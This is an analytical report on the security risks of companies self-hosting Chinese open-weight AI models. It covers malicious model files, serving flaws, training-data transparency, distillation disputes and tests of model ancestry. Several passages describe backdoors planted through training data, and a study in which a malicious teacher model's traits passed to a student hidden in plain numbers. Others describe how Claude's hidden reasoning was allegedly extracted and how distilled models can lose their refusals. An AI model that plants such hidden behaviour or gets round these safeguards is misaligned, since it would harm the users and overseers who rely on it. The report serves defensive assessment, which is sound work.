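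Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called it the most prominent holdout, and critics accused it of wanting to protect its closed models from competition. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website on 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

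Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. He argues that American businesses' use of Chinese weights is irrelevant to this threat, because the most dangerous model may be one that a laboratory trains in secret and gives only to China's army and security ministry. He also worries about powerful models that help attackers or have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He accepts that open-weight models may carry more of this risk than closed ones, since nobody can monitor their use or recall them. But he says a ban on business use would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

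He would instead keep advanced chips from China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, wherever they come from. He adds that this testing would have to be global and include China to be effective.

Amodei agrees with much of the letter, including its claims about cost, competition and customers' control. He does not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years. He wants rigorous testing to settle these questions.

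Neither Amodei nor the signatories say much about the risk to a startup that a fault already in the weights will harm it or its customers. Amodei comes closest when he mentions alignment problems, for which he recommends testing, but testing would help only if it could find the fault. His view on bans deserves attention because his company would gain if the government removed its cheapest competitors, yet he says a ban would protect American AI companies without addressing the dangers he cares about.

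OpenAI signed the letter. Later, at a conference in Dublin in October, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told businesses to consider the "safety and security elements" of Chinese models and to prefer Western ones for cybersecurity. Global Times' *OpenAI CFO's claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026) responded by quoting an unnamed Chinese expert, who said that deployment, data isolation and access permissions matter more than a developer's location. Sacks's position is similar. Neither Friar, whose company sells a competing product, nor Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper defending its country's industry, offered test results.

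### Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2

Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 attack gave the signatories their best example. Closed models had blocked the company's analysis, so it ran Zhipu's GLM 5.2 on its own hardware. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this let its security team reconstruct the order of events, extract signs of the intrusion that defenders could search for, identify which credentials the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that the closed models failed because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) quotes a complaint from the same account that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy".

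The episode strongly supports the argument about control. The vendor of a closed model decides what its customers may ask, and an automatic filter can enforce that decision during an emergency. A security team that wants to be sure of having a model then has good reason to host one itself.

Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2 is much weaker evidence that Chinese weights are safe. The team used the model to read records and could check its findings against the logs. A model that writes code with hidden faults might have done that job perfectly. The model's Chinese origin helped only in that a Chinese laboratory had published something good enough. An American open-weight model of similar ability, without the same filters, would presumably have worked too. Hugging Face's business includes hosting open models, so it had a strong reason to tell the story, though nothing suggests that the account is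 wrong.

### DeepSeek's exposed database and its app

Self-hosting prevents the kind of data exposure that DeepSeek's users faced in early 2025. On 29 January, nine days after the release of R1, the cloud security company Wiz reported that it had found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could read without a password. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations in plain text and secret keys for the company's systems. An outsider might also have been able to get further into DeepSeek's network. DeepSeek secured the database soon after Wiz alerted it.

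An American startup running R1 on its own server that week had no conversations in that database, and its copy of the weights did not change when DeepSeek fixed the problem. Wiz found careless administration at a company that had grown enormously in a few days. Adopters learned a good deal from this about DeepSeek as a host, but nothing about how R1 behaves.

The regulators' measures mostly targeted DeepSeek's app. According to the Atlantic Council, Germany's federal data protection authority found in 2025 that the app unlawfully transferred German users' data to China, and asked Apple and Google to remove it from their stores. Italy's regulator blocked DeepSeek from processing Italians' data. Australia and several American agencies barred the app from official devices. NowSecure, a security company, examined the iPhone version in February 2025 and found that it sent some data unencrypted.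 A startup that never installs the app avoids these problems.

American services have leaked user data too. In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, and OpenAI took the service offline to fix it. A company that keeps its prompts on its own machines avoids leaks caused by a vendor's mistakes, whatever the vendor's country, but it can still leak prompts through its own mistakes.

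### What self-hosting removes and what it leaves

| Concern | Using the developer's service | Running a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read prompts | The developer | The adopter, plus anyone its own software or agents send them to |
| Changes and withdrawal | The developer can change or end the service | The adopter keeps the version it has |
| Theft of stored conversations | Depends on the developer's security | Depends on the adopter's security |
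| Repairs | The developer can fix a fault for all customers at once | The adopter has to notice the fault and install a new version |
| Filtering and monitoring of misuse | The developer may do it | The adopter has to do it |
| Behaviour that came from training | Present | Present and unchanged |

For a startup worried about who reads its customers' messages, running the model on its own server solves most of the problem. But security staff at F5, a company that sells network security products, note that anyone who runs these models locally must also secure them, which can be a considerable barrier. A developer's service may also block abusive requests before they reach the model, and a downloaded copy lacks that filter. Hall writes in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the spread of Chinese open-weight models has exposed the limits of safeguards that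 depend on the developer.

The table's last row is the hardest to reconcile with the "ordinary component" view. Willison's *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert on companies that refuse to use Qwen and DeepSeek even on their own premises, although some of the people involved know that weights alone cannot reveal anything to their creators. Willison comments that the root problem is that the training data is closed, so nobody can conclusively rule out that a model adds backdoors to the code it generates. Knowing who runs the server, which is what matters to Sacks, does not rule out such backdoors.

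### Files that run code when a program opens them

If a model is an ordinary software component, it has ordinary software risks, and attackers have already exploited several of them. The best known comes from Python's pickle format, which was for years the usual way to save models made with PyTorch, the most popular training toolkit. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding an object in memory, and one of those instructions can call any function on the machine. An attacker can add a command that downloads a program or gives an outsider control, and it runs as soon as an engineer loads the file.

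In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two such models on Hugging Face. Each contained a command that connected the victim's machine to an outside server and let whoever ran that server control the machine. The attackers had compressed the files in an unusual way, and Hugging Face's scanner did not flag them. The files were broken and could not load as working models, but pickle instructions run in order, so the malicious ones at the start ran before loading failed.

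Two repositories are not many. Protect AI found suspicious files in far more, 51,700 models, but these were fewer than 4 percent of the roughly 1.4 million repositories it had scanned by April 2025. Many of the files used a function that could be dangerous but probably wasn't. Neither count measures a startup's chance of downloading something harmful, because hardly anyone opens most of the repositories on Hugging Face and attackers target the names that people search for.

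Hugging Face's safetensors format is a good remedy for this problem. A safetensors file begins with a short description of each block of numbers (its name, size and position), followed by the numbers themselves, and the format has no way to express a command. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's loader has also refused by default to run most functions in a pickle file. That April, PyTorch's developers disclosed that in earlier versions an attacker could bypass this restriction even when a user had switched it on. F5 advises avoiding pickle files from untrusted sources and using safetensors wherever possible. Large developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, already publish models in this format.

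### Repository code and borrowed names

A model's weights need code that implements its design. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many engineers use to load models, includes that code for well-known designs. A developer who invents a new design can put the code for it in Python files beside the weights in the repository. Transformers runs those files only if the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code, which lets the repository's owner run any program on the user's machine.

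Reputable developers often ask users to turn on a setting that lets a model's own Python code run when the model loads. Moonshot's published commands for running Kimi K2 include the setting, as did Microsoft's for its Phi-3 models in 2024. A startup that wants to use a new model within a week of its release may have no other easy way to load it. The startup can read the Python files first, which takes an hour or two, but most people skip this step. Even a file of plain settings can be dangerous if the software that reads it has a flaw. TechRepublic describes a flaw in Transformers that let a malicious configuration file run code on affected systems.

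An attack in May 2026 showed how little of this risk depends on the model itself. OpenAI had published a small open model for filtering private information out of text. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found an imitation of it on Hugging Face, with a loading script that secretly installed a program that stole passwords and other credentials from Windows machines. Later reports blamed a Chinese hacking group. Someone who chose an American model for safety, but picked the imitation from the search results by mistake, would still have had their passwords stolen.

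That month Tech Jack Solutions (2026), in an advisory on an incident involving Hugging Face, pointed out that AI teams often work outside the controls their companies apply to other software. It recommended that companies review or approve repositories before using them, and keep data scientists' credentials away from production machines.

An attacker can also take over a name that once belonged to a genuine model. Hugging Face identifies a model by its owner's name and the model's name. If an owner deletes their account, someone else may be able to register the same account name and create a model with the old name. In September 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that this worked against Google's and Microsoft's services. Unit 42 registered abandoned names that the companies' model catalogues still listed, uploaded files with hidden commands,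 and gained access to the machines on which the services deployed the models. Google then began checking its catalogue daily for abandoned names. Unit 42 also found thousands of public software projects that referred to models by names an attacker might claim.

The usual defence is pinning, which means setting the loading program to accept only one version of a repository. Each change to the repository creates a new version with its own identifier, and an unpinned program loads the current one. A server that restarts may then download weights or code that nobody at the company has tested. A downloaded file stays fixed, as defenders of self-hosting say, but a self-hosted service stays fixed only if someone has configured it to. Keeping a copy in the company's own storage is even safer than pinning.

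### Flaws in serving software

Serving software has flaws, like any other program that accepts requests from a network. In November 2025 the security company Oligo reported that programmers had copied the same unsafe code between several serving programs, including vLLM, SGLang and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. The code accepted data in Python's pickle format over a network connection, so anyone who could reach that connection could run commands on a machine with expensive chips and, quite possibly, customers' conversations. The flaw did not depend on which model was running, so a startup serving Meta's Llama was as exposed as one serving Qwen.

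Some adopters skip the basic precautions. In September 2025, Cisco's researchers searched the internet for servers running Ollama, a popular program for using models on one's own computer, and found more than 1,100 that anyone could reach. About a fifth of them would answer a stranger's prompts. The people running these servers, who may have chosen self-hosting for privacy, had made roughly the same mistake as DeepSeek made with its database, on a smaller scale.

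Timely updates, firewalls and passwords deal with most of these problems, and any competent operations team knows how to use them. The case for treating the model as an ordinary component is strongest here, because companies have decades of practice with such problems and can buy tools for nearly all of them.

### What a valid hash proves

A cryptographic hash, a short value calculated from a file's contents, lets a company confirm that the file has not changed. The usual method, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any size. Altering one weight among a trillion changes about half of those bits, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If an engineer records the hash of the file she tested and the file on the production server has the same hash, she can be confident that the two are identical. TechRepublic advises companies to keep a list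 of their models with the hash, source, version and licence of each.

Comparing hashes is useful only if the recorded hash is trustworthy. An attacker who takes over a developer's account can replace both the file and the hash displayed beside it. Digital signatures make this harder. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, so the attacker would need the secret key as well as the account. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first full version of a tool for signing models this way. The tool protects only people who download from developers that use it.

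Neither method can detect anything that happened before the developer saved the file. Suppose a developer trains a model on millions of ordinary programming examples and a few hundred that teach it to leave a security hole whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. The developer then saves the weights in safetensors format, calculates the hash and signs it. A startup downloads the file, finds no executable code, confirms that the hash matches and the signature is valid, and pins the version. These checks correctly establish that the startup has the file the developer released, but the model will still write the security hole when the phrase appears.

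Hashes are also little help with derivatives. Fine-tuning a model or compressing it to run on cheaper chips changes the weights and therefore the hash. A startup that downloads a compressed copy of R1 from a stranger's account can use the hash to check that the stranger's file arrived intact, but not that the stranger started from R1 or made no other changes.

### Where the two views part

Fedasiuk and the letter's signatories could probably agree on most of this advice about files, names and servers. They differ over what may remain in the weights after a company has followed the advice. Three factual questions bear on this disagreement.

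A company that treats weights as a component assumes that it can learn enough about a model's training data and the earlier models it was built from to identify the supplier and judge the supplier's work. Rakuten's users could do so only after someone read the configuration files.

The security of a self-hosted model depends partly on whether someone can plant behaviour that survives an adopter's tests and further training, and whether anyone can find it afterwards. According to War on the Rocks, a security policy publication, "no certification can guarantee the absence of a backdoor", even in a mid-sized model. If good detection methods exist, open weights have an advantage, because one thorough examination serves everyone who holds that version. Without such methods, adopters of a compromised model are left with the planted behaviour for as long as they use that version.

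A developer with no bad intentions can still release a model that attackers easily hijack or that writes insecure code. If the Chinese models that companies use did markedly worse in tests for these flaws than American open-weight and closed models, a startup would have reason to care who made its model even if nobody had planted anything in it.

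## What is known about training data and ancestry

A company can learn about a model's origins by reading what its developer has published about the training data, or by testing the model for traces of earlier models. Developers' accounts are short, and outsiders can rarely check them. Ancestry tests are often more conclusive, at least for someone who has the weights of both the model and its suspected ancestor.

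### What developers write about their data

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the training text for DeepSeek's 2026 models in two paragraphs. The company started with the data for V3 and expanded it to more than 32 trillion tokens of mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and "other high-quality categories". It filtered out web pages that programs had generated in bulk and gave priority to scientific papers and technical reports. The paper names no website, dataset or supplier. It does give the learning rates, the number of layers and the numerical limits that kept training stable, so DeepSeek is more open about its engineering than about the sources of its data.

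The table compares V4 with Alibaba's report on Qwen3 (May 2025), Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 (July 2025), OpenAI's model card for its open-weight gpt-oss models (August 2025), Anthropic's system card for the closed model Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), and Olmo 3 (November 2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

| Model | Sources | Filtering and human labelling | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
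| DeepSeek V4 (open-weight) | Broad categories only | Removes bulk-generated pages; "minimal" human annotation in later training | Outputs of DeepSeek's own specialist models |
| Qwen3 (open-weight) | 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, some extracted from PDFs | Automatic labels for subject, quality and safety; people check some hard answers | Trillions of tokens from earlier Qwen models |
| Kimi K2 (open-weight) | 15.5 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and "knowledge" | Quality checks by category; people and models judge sample answers | Rewritten reference texts; simulated tasks with invented tools |
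| gpt-oss (open-weight) | "Trillions" of tokens, mainly science, code and general knowledge | A filter for dangerous material, especially in biology; no account of human labelling | No account |
| Claude Opus 4 (closed) | Public web, non-public data from third parties, users who opted in | Deduplication and classification; paid labellers | Text generated inside Anthropic |
| Olmo 3 (fully open) | The text itself, about 6 trillion tokens | The filtering code itself | The data itself, with the models that wrote it |

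The American open-weight model has the least detailed description of the six. None of the first five descriptions would let anyone look for a particular document or judge how well a filter worked. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that some researchers have greatly reduced what a model knows about biological weapons by filtering its training text, while another team found a filter ineffective for gpt-oss. It adds that the difference is hard to explain because model cards often leave out how much data the developer removed.

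Human labelling is also becoming a smaller part of training. For tasks without a checkable answer, DeepSeek uses V4 itself to grade attempts against written criteria. An assessor who wanted to know what V4 learned to prefer would need to see those criteria, which probably matter more than any guidelines for human labellers.

Olmo 3's files show that the Allen Institute taught the model which answers to prefer by pairing answers from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B with worse ones from a much smaller Qwen3 model. A summary might well have left this out. It means that Olmo, like Inkling, relies partly on Chinese work, but Olmo's users can download and read the exact answers.

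A Stanford-led team publishes the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 questions about data, computing, testing and use. In the December 2025 edition, the average was about 40. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26. The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the team had since changed some questions and added several less forthcoming companies. Publishing weights evidently does not ensure openness about other aspects of a model, since DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, all well known for open-weight models, scored below Anthropic and OpenAI, whose main products are closed.

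### The European Union's required summary

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers that place a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. Under the European Commission's template, developers must name the main public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most scraped text. Large companies must list the top 10 percent of domains, and small ones the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A developer that trained on synthetic data must also name any commercially available model that produced that data, which would cover distillation from Claude or GPT.

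Open-weight developers have to publish this summary too. The Act does exempt developers of freely licensed models from keeping technical documentation for regulators and from informing companies that build on the model. This exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. DeepSeek's largest V4 model is close to that threshold. The usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, not counting any training after the first stage.

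Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before 2 August 2025, which include R1, Qwen3 and the original Kimi K2. V4 and Kimi K3 came later and don't get this delay. It is unclear whether DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot has published a summary for any of its newer models. The two paragraphs in DeepSeek's paper would not satisfy the template, because they name no datasets or domains. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

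A startup that fine-tunes one of these models usually does not have this duty. Under the Commission's guidelines, it becomes the provider of a new model only if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

Even a complete summary of training data would be of limited use for security. A list of domains can show that a developer used text from a large programming forum, but not which posts. The summary could help establish a model's ancestry. If a developer named Claude as a source of synthetic data, that would settle a question that American officials and Chinese companies have argued about all year.

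### How distillation works

A developer that wants to distil another company's model (the teacher) into its own (the student) first collects prompts, perhaps millions of them, that test the skills it wants the student to learn. It sends them to the teacher and saves the replies. It then checks the replies, for example by running any code in them or having another model grade them, and throws out the poor ones. It fine-tunes the student to predict the rest.

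The last step is ordinary training on the next token. For a prompt x and a saved reply made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the developer adjusts the student's weights to reduce

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability the student gives to the token that the teacher actually wrote. Averaged over many unfiltered replies, this sum equals a fixed amount, which reflects the teacher's own randomness, plus a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Reducing it therefore pulls the student towards the teacher on those prompts. Nothing in the formula makes them agree on prompts that the developer never sent.

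A developer that owns the teacher model can train a student more effectively, because it can use the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models as teachers, then combined their skills in one student. The student wrote its own answers and learned from the specialists' probabilities at each token.

Sellers of closed models usually show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to make copying harder. Anthropic's report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes one way to get the full reasoning. Claude's replies carried an encoded reference to it so that a later request could continue from the previous one. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to write out the reasoning.

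### The joint advisory of 8 September 2026

The fullest official account of which developers distilled whose models is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. It accuses six developers of extracting billions of tokens since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Anthropic has published its own counts of exchanges with Claude, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and again in September. The entry for Z.ai (Zhipu) draws on Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*.

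| Developer | Source models according to the agencies | Exchanges with Claude according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Claude models up to Fable 5, GPT-3 to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Grok Code Fast-1 | Over 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| Alibaba | Claude 4, Opus and Sonnet, GPT-5 | Over 151 million, May to July 2026 |
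| MiniMax | Claude Sonnet 4, Opus and Claude Code, Gemini 1 to 3 Pro | Over 13 million, reported in February 2026 |
| StepFun | Claude 4.1 and 4.5 models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | No count |
| Z.ai | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July 2026 |

The agencies published no request logs, account records or sample exchanges, so readers have to take the list on trust. Some of its dates cannot be right. The agencies say DeepSeek used the listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, before any of the Claude models on the list, and Anthropic did not release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025. The agencies may have meant the later updates of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released. Such an error doesn't show that the accusation is false, but it makes the list a poor guide to which teacher model influenced which version.

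Anthropic says it identified the companies by matching internet addresses and payment methods across accounts, and that information in some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence is fairly strong if Anthropic describes it correctly, but outsiders cannot examine it, and Anthropic competes with all six companies.

The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges ran to 5,000 tokens, the total would be about 750 billion tokens, or 2 percent of what Alibaba used to train Qwen3-Max. That is too little to supply a model's general knowledge but an enormous amount of fine-tuning data, and Claude could easily have supplied much of Qwen's skill at coding and long tasks. Moonshot would have had only about five weeks to collect Fable 5's answers and train K3 on them, since Anthropic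 published Fable 5's system card on 9 June 2026 and Moonshot presented K3 on 16 July.

Outsiders had already looked for evidence of distillation in K3's answers. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes a widely shared screenshot in which the model called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that it did so in a significant share of answers. Distillation could explain this, but so could training on the many Claude conversations that people have posted online. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers pointed to the lack of evidence for the White House's claim about K3.

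The Chinese government has replied more fully than the six companies, none of which answered The Next Web's requests for comment (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). China's commerce ministry called the advisory groundless and distillation "a common practice" (Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, 2026). A ministry spokesperson also called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use themselves (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate but objects to the fake accounts and the breach of its terms.

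DeepSeek had written a year earlier, in material published with its R1 paper in *Nature*, that V3's base model had learned from ordinary web pages and e-books, that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the company had not added such answers deliberately. The agencies' account contradicts this, and nobody can tell which is right without DeepSeek's data or the American companies' logs.

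### What distillation changes for an adopter

Most of the dispute over distillation is about money and law. A startup that downloads Kimi K3 has not broken Anthropic's terms, because it never agreed to them for that purpose. It could still suffer if the US government imposed sanctions on Moonshot, or if a court restricted products built on disputed models. The House committees seem to accept distillation itself. According to Mint, they want American open-weight developers to have "lawful access" to leading American models for training.

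The main security worry is that distillation can transfer a model's skills without its tendency to refuse harmful requests. A distiller asks for solved coding problems and seldom for refusals. Anthropic reports from its own experiments that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound, since general problem-solving skill carries over to most fields. Most of that danger is to the public. The risk to the adopter is that its chatbot may comply with requests that the original model would have refused, but the adopter can test for this directly.

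Distillation can also introduce errors that the developer doesn't know about. The three agencies advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect copying. According to Help Net Security, this can mean giving shallower reasoning, varying the style, or secretly answering with a weaker model. A distiller that doesn't notice will train its student on the altered answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time. So far the newest Chinese models have kept improving, which suggests that their developers either catch most altered answers or receive few of them.

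A student model's behaviour also depends on what the developer asks the teacher to write. In February Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to produce "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to steer conversations away from them. If so, the slant came from DeepSeek's instructions, and an adopter could not have learned of it from a label reading "distilled from Claude".

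Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some requests from customers of their own services to Claude and kept the answers for training. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, some containing companies' internal code and working passwords. Customers who had accepted that Moonshot would see their prompts had not agreed to have them sent to Anthropic through a chain of fake accounts. Self-hosting avoids this. The forwarding would also mislead anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service, because some of the answers would have come from Claude.

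### Subliminal learning

In July 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues published *Subliminal Learning*, which showed that distillation can pass on traits that nobody can see in the data. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded replies containing anything but correctly formatted numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the rest. The copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent before fine-tuning. Copies trained on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano without the owl prompt showed no such shift.

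The researchers then tested a harmful trait, using as the teacher a model that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the teacher's output and trained a student on the rest. The student gave malicious answers to nearly 10 percent of neutral questions, while the original model gave none. Training on the teacher's written solutions to school mathematics problems also passed on the trait, even after the researchers had filtered out wrong and suspicious solutions.

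The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. Training a Qwen student on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano did not produce it. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, apparently because OpenAI had started both from the same initial weights.

A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and student both begin with weights θ, and fine-tuning moves the teacher a small distance to θ + εu, where u is the direction of the change. On any input x, their outputs then differ by about εJ(x)u, where J(x) records how each output responds to a small change in each weight. Training the student to reduce this difference moves its weights by an amount proportional to the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)u. The component of this movement along u is proportional to the average of ‖J(x)u‖², which cannot be negative. So the student moves in the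 teacher's direction, or at worst not along it at all, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from a different base model, J is different, and training on the same teacher outputs moves its weights in an unrelated direction.

The calculation covers one small training step, and real training takes thousands, so it explains the experiments but doesn't predict how strong the effect will be. It does suggest that if Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers, hidden traits of this kind should not have passed to Kimi, because the two models started from different weights. A startup that fine-tunes Qwen on text written by a stranger's Qwen derivative is much more exposed. The same is true of a developer that combines specialist models made from one base model, as DeepSeek did for V4, since a fault in one of them might spread to the final model. An assessor therefore needs to know which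 base model a derivative came from, even when all its fine-tuning data looks harmless.

### How an outsider found Kimi K2.5 in Composer 2

Anysphere did not mention Moonshot when it announced Composer 2 in March 2026. Within a day or so, a developer who posts as Fynn noticed a model identifier in the traffic between Cursor and Anysphere's servers and published it on X. The identifier contained "kimi-k2p5-rl", which reads naturally as Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning. A Moonshot employee reportedly added that Composer 2's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, was identical to Kimi's.

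Anysphere then confirmed the connection. One of its executives wrote that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used for the final model, and a co-founder said that not naming Kimi at the start was a mistake. Moonshot said that Anysphere had used the model under a commercial arrangement with the hosting company Fireworks AI. If the executive's figure is right, Anysphere's own training used about three times as much computing as the original model, far above the one-third threshold at which the EU would treat Anysphere as the provider of a new model.

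Fynn identified the base model without statistics, from a name that somebody had forgotten to change. Many discoveries of this kind depend on similar carelessness, including the one for Rakuten AI 3.0, where configuration files revealed the base. A company that wanted to hide the base model could have quickly renamed it, and customers without the weights would then have had much weaker evidence.

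### Testing whether one model descends from another

An engineer checking whether a downloaded model was fine-tuned from another can start by comparing their configuration files, which list the number of layers, their width and other design details. Simple fine-tuning is unlikely if the designs differ, but a match is only weak evidence of it because developers copy designs that work. For example, DeepSeek's largest V4 model and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both have 61 layers, a width of 7,168 and 384 routed experts (sub-networks of which only a few handle each token). Moonshot adapted the design of DeepSeek's V3 but trained its own weights from scratch.

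Tokenizers are more distinctive, since two teams that build one separately will produce different lists of word pieces. Derivatives usually keep the original model's tokenizer because changing it is awkward, but anyone can adopt a published tokenizer for a new model. An API customer can sometimes compare tokenizers by sending odd strings and checking how many tokens are billed, unless the seller hides or alters the counts.

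Comparing two models' weights gives the best evidence of whether they are related. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used the fact that shuffling the units within a network's layers, along with their connections, doesn't change its outputs. Two models that began from separate random weights should therefore be no more similar in their actual order than after a random shuffle. The researchers measure the similarity, then shuffle one model many times and count how often the similarity is at least as high. If the actual order gives a higher similarity than all of 99 shuffles, the probability of that happening with unrelated models is 1 in 100. They tested all 210 pairs of 21 models and correctly identified every related pair.

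Someone could try to hide a model's parent by shuffling the model's units before publishing it. The same researchers designed a second test for this, which first matches units by how they respond to text. It still worked after they retrained individual layers from scratch, and it could identify which parts of a larger model Meta had kept when cutting it down to a smaller one. However, it does not give exact error probabilities. Enough retraining of every layer should erase the resemblance, but nobody has established how much that takes for a model with a trillion weights.

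In July 2025, an anonymous group used a cruder measure, comparing simple statistics of the weights in each layer, and reported a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B. Huawei publicly denied that it had built on another company's model, and a reply on its team's behalf argued that the same measure gave high values for models that nobody thinks are related. Such a correlation is weak evidence of shared ancestry until someone has measured how often unrelated models reach it.

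If the weights are unavailable, an assessor has to compare outputs. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) sent the same prompts to a suspected parent and child and counted how often both produced the same next token. They compared this with the agreement between the child and a set of unrelated models. Across more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of those the test labelled as derivatives were derivatives, and it found 80 to 90 percent of all the derivatives. The largest model tested had 4 billion weights, and the error rates could be different for much larger models like Kimi K2.5. Heavy reinforcement learning also changes which tokens a model tends to produce, so the parent of a product like Composer 2 would be hard to detect this way.

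Testing through an API also assumes that the same model answers every request. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models with Meta's published weights and found that 11 gave measurably different outputs. Compression to save money could explain many of these differences. Their test detected such changes about 77 percent of the time in the median case, so it may have missed altered models among the other 20 services.

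None of the weight tests can reveal distillation, because a student model that starts from fresh random weights is statistically independent of its teacher, even if it learned everything from the teacher's answers. Comparing outputs may show a resemblance, but this could also arise because both models learned from the same web pages. Casper and colleagues discuss watermarks, which a developer builds into a model so that others can recognise it later, but no method yet produces watermarks that are both well hidden and hard to remove. For now, the best evidence of distillation is in the request logs held by the teacher's owner.

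### What complete data would and would not settle

When an open-weight model with unpublished training data behaves strangely, an assessor can describe the behaviour but usually can't trace its cause. If a model recommends an insecure encryption setting, for example, the advice might come from one widely copied tutorial, an old manual, or text that somebody planted. With Olmo 3, the assessor could search the training data for the setting, see how often it appears and who wrote it, then remove those documents and retrain a small model to see whether the advice changes. With Qwen or gpt-oss, she can only keep questioning the model. She also can't check whether the developer trained it on the tests used to advertise it.

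She cannot confirm the developer's account of its training either, although DeepSeek has removed one technical obstacle. Its engineers rewrote their software so that repeating a calculation gives the same result to the last bit, mainly to make faults easier to find. An auditor with the data, the code and two saved versions of V4 could in principle rerun the training between them and check that the result matched. Casper and colleagues list such proofs of training among the methods that still need research. DeepSeek would have to let the auditor see the data, and rerunning the whole process would cost about as much as the original training.

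Even if developers published all their training data, there would be far more text than anyone could read. One person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 180,000 years to read V4's 32 trillion tokens. Programs can search all of it, but only for something the searcher can describe. If each ran to 1,000 tokens, the 250 documents in the backdoor research that Fedasiuk cites would make up less than one part in 100 million of V4's data. The subliminal learning experiments are more discouraging, because the researchers had every training example and knew what they were looking for, yet saw only numbers.

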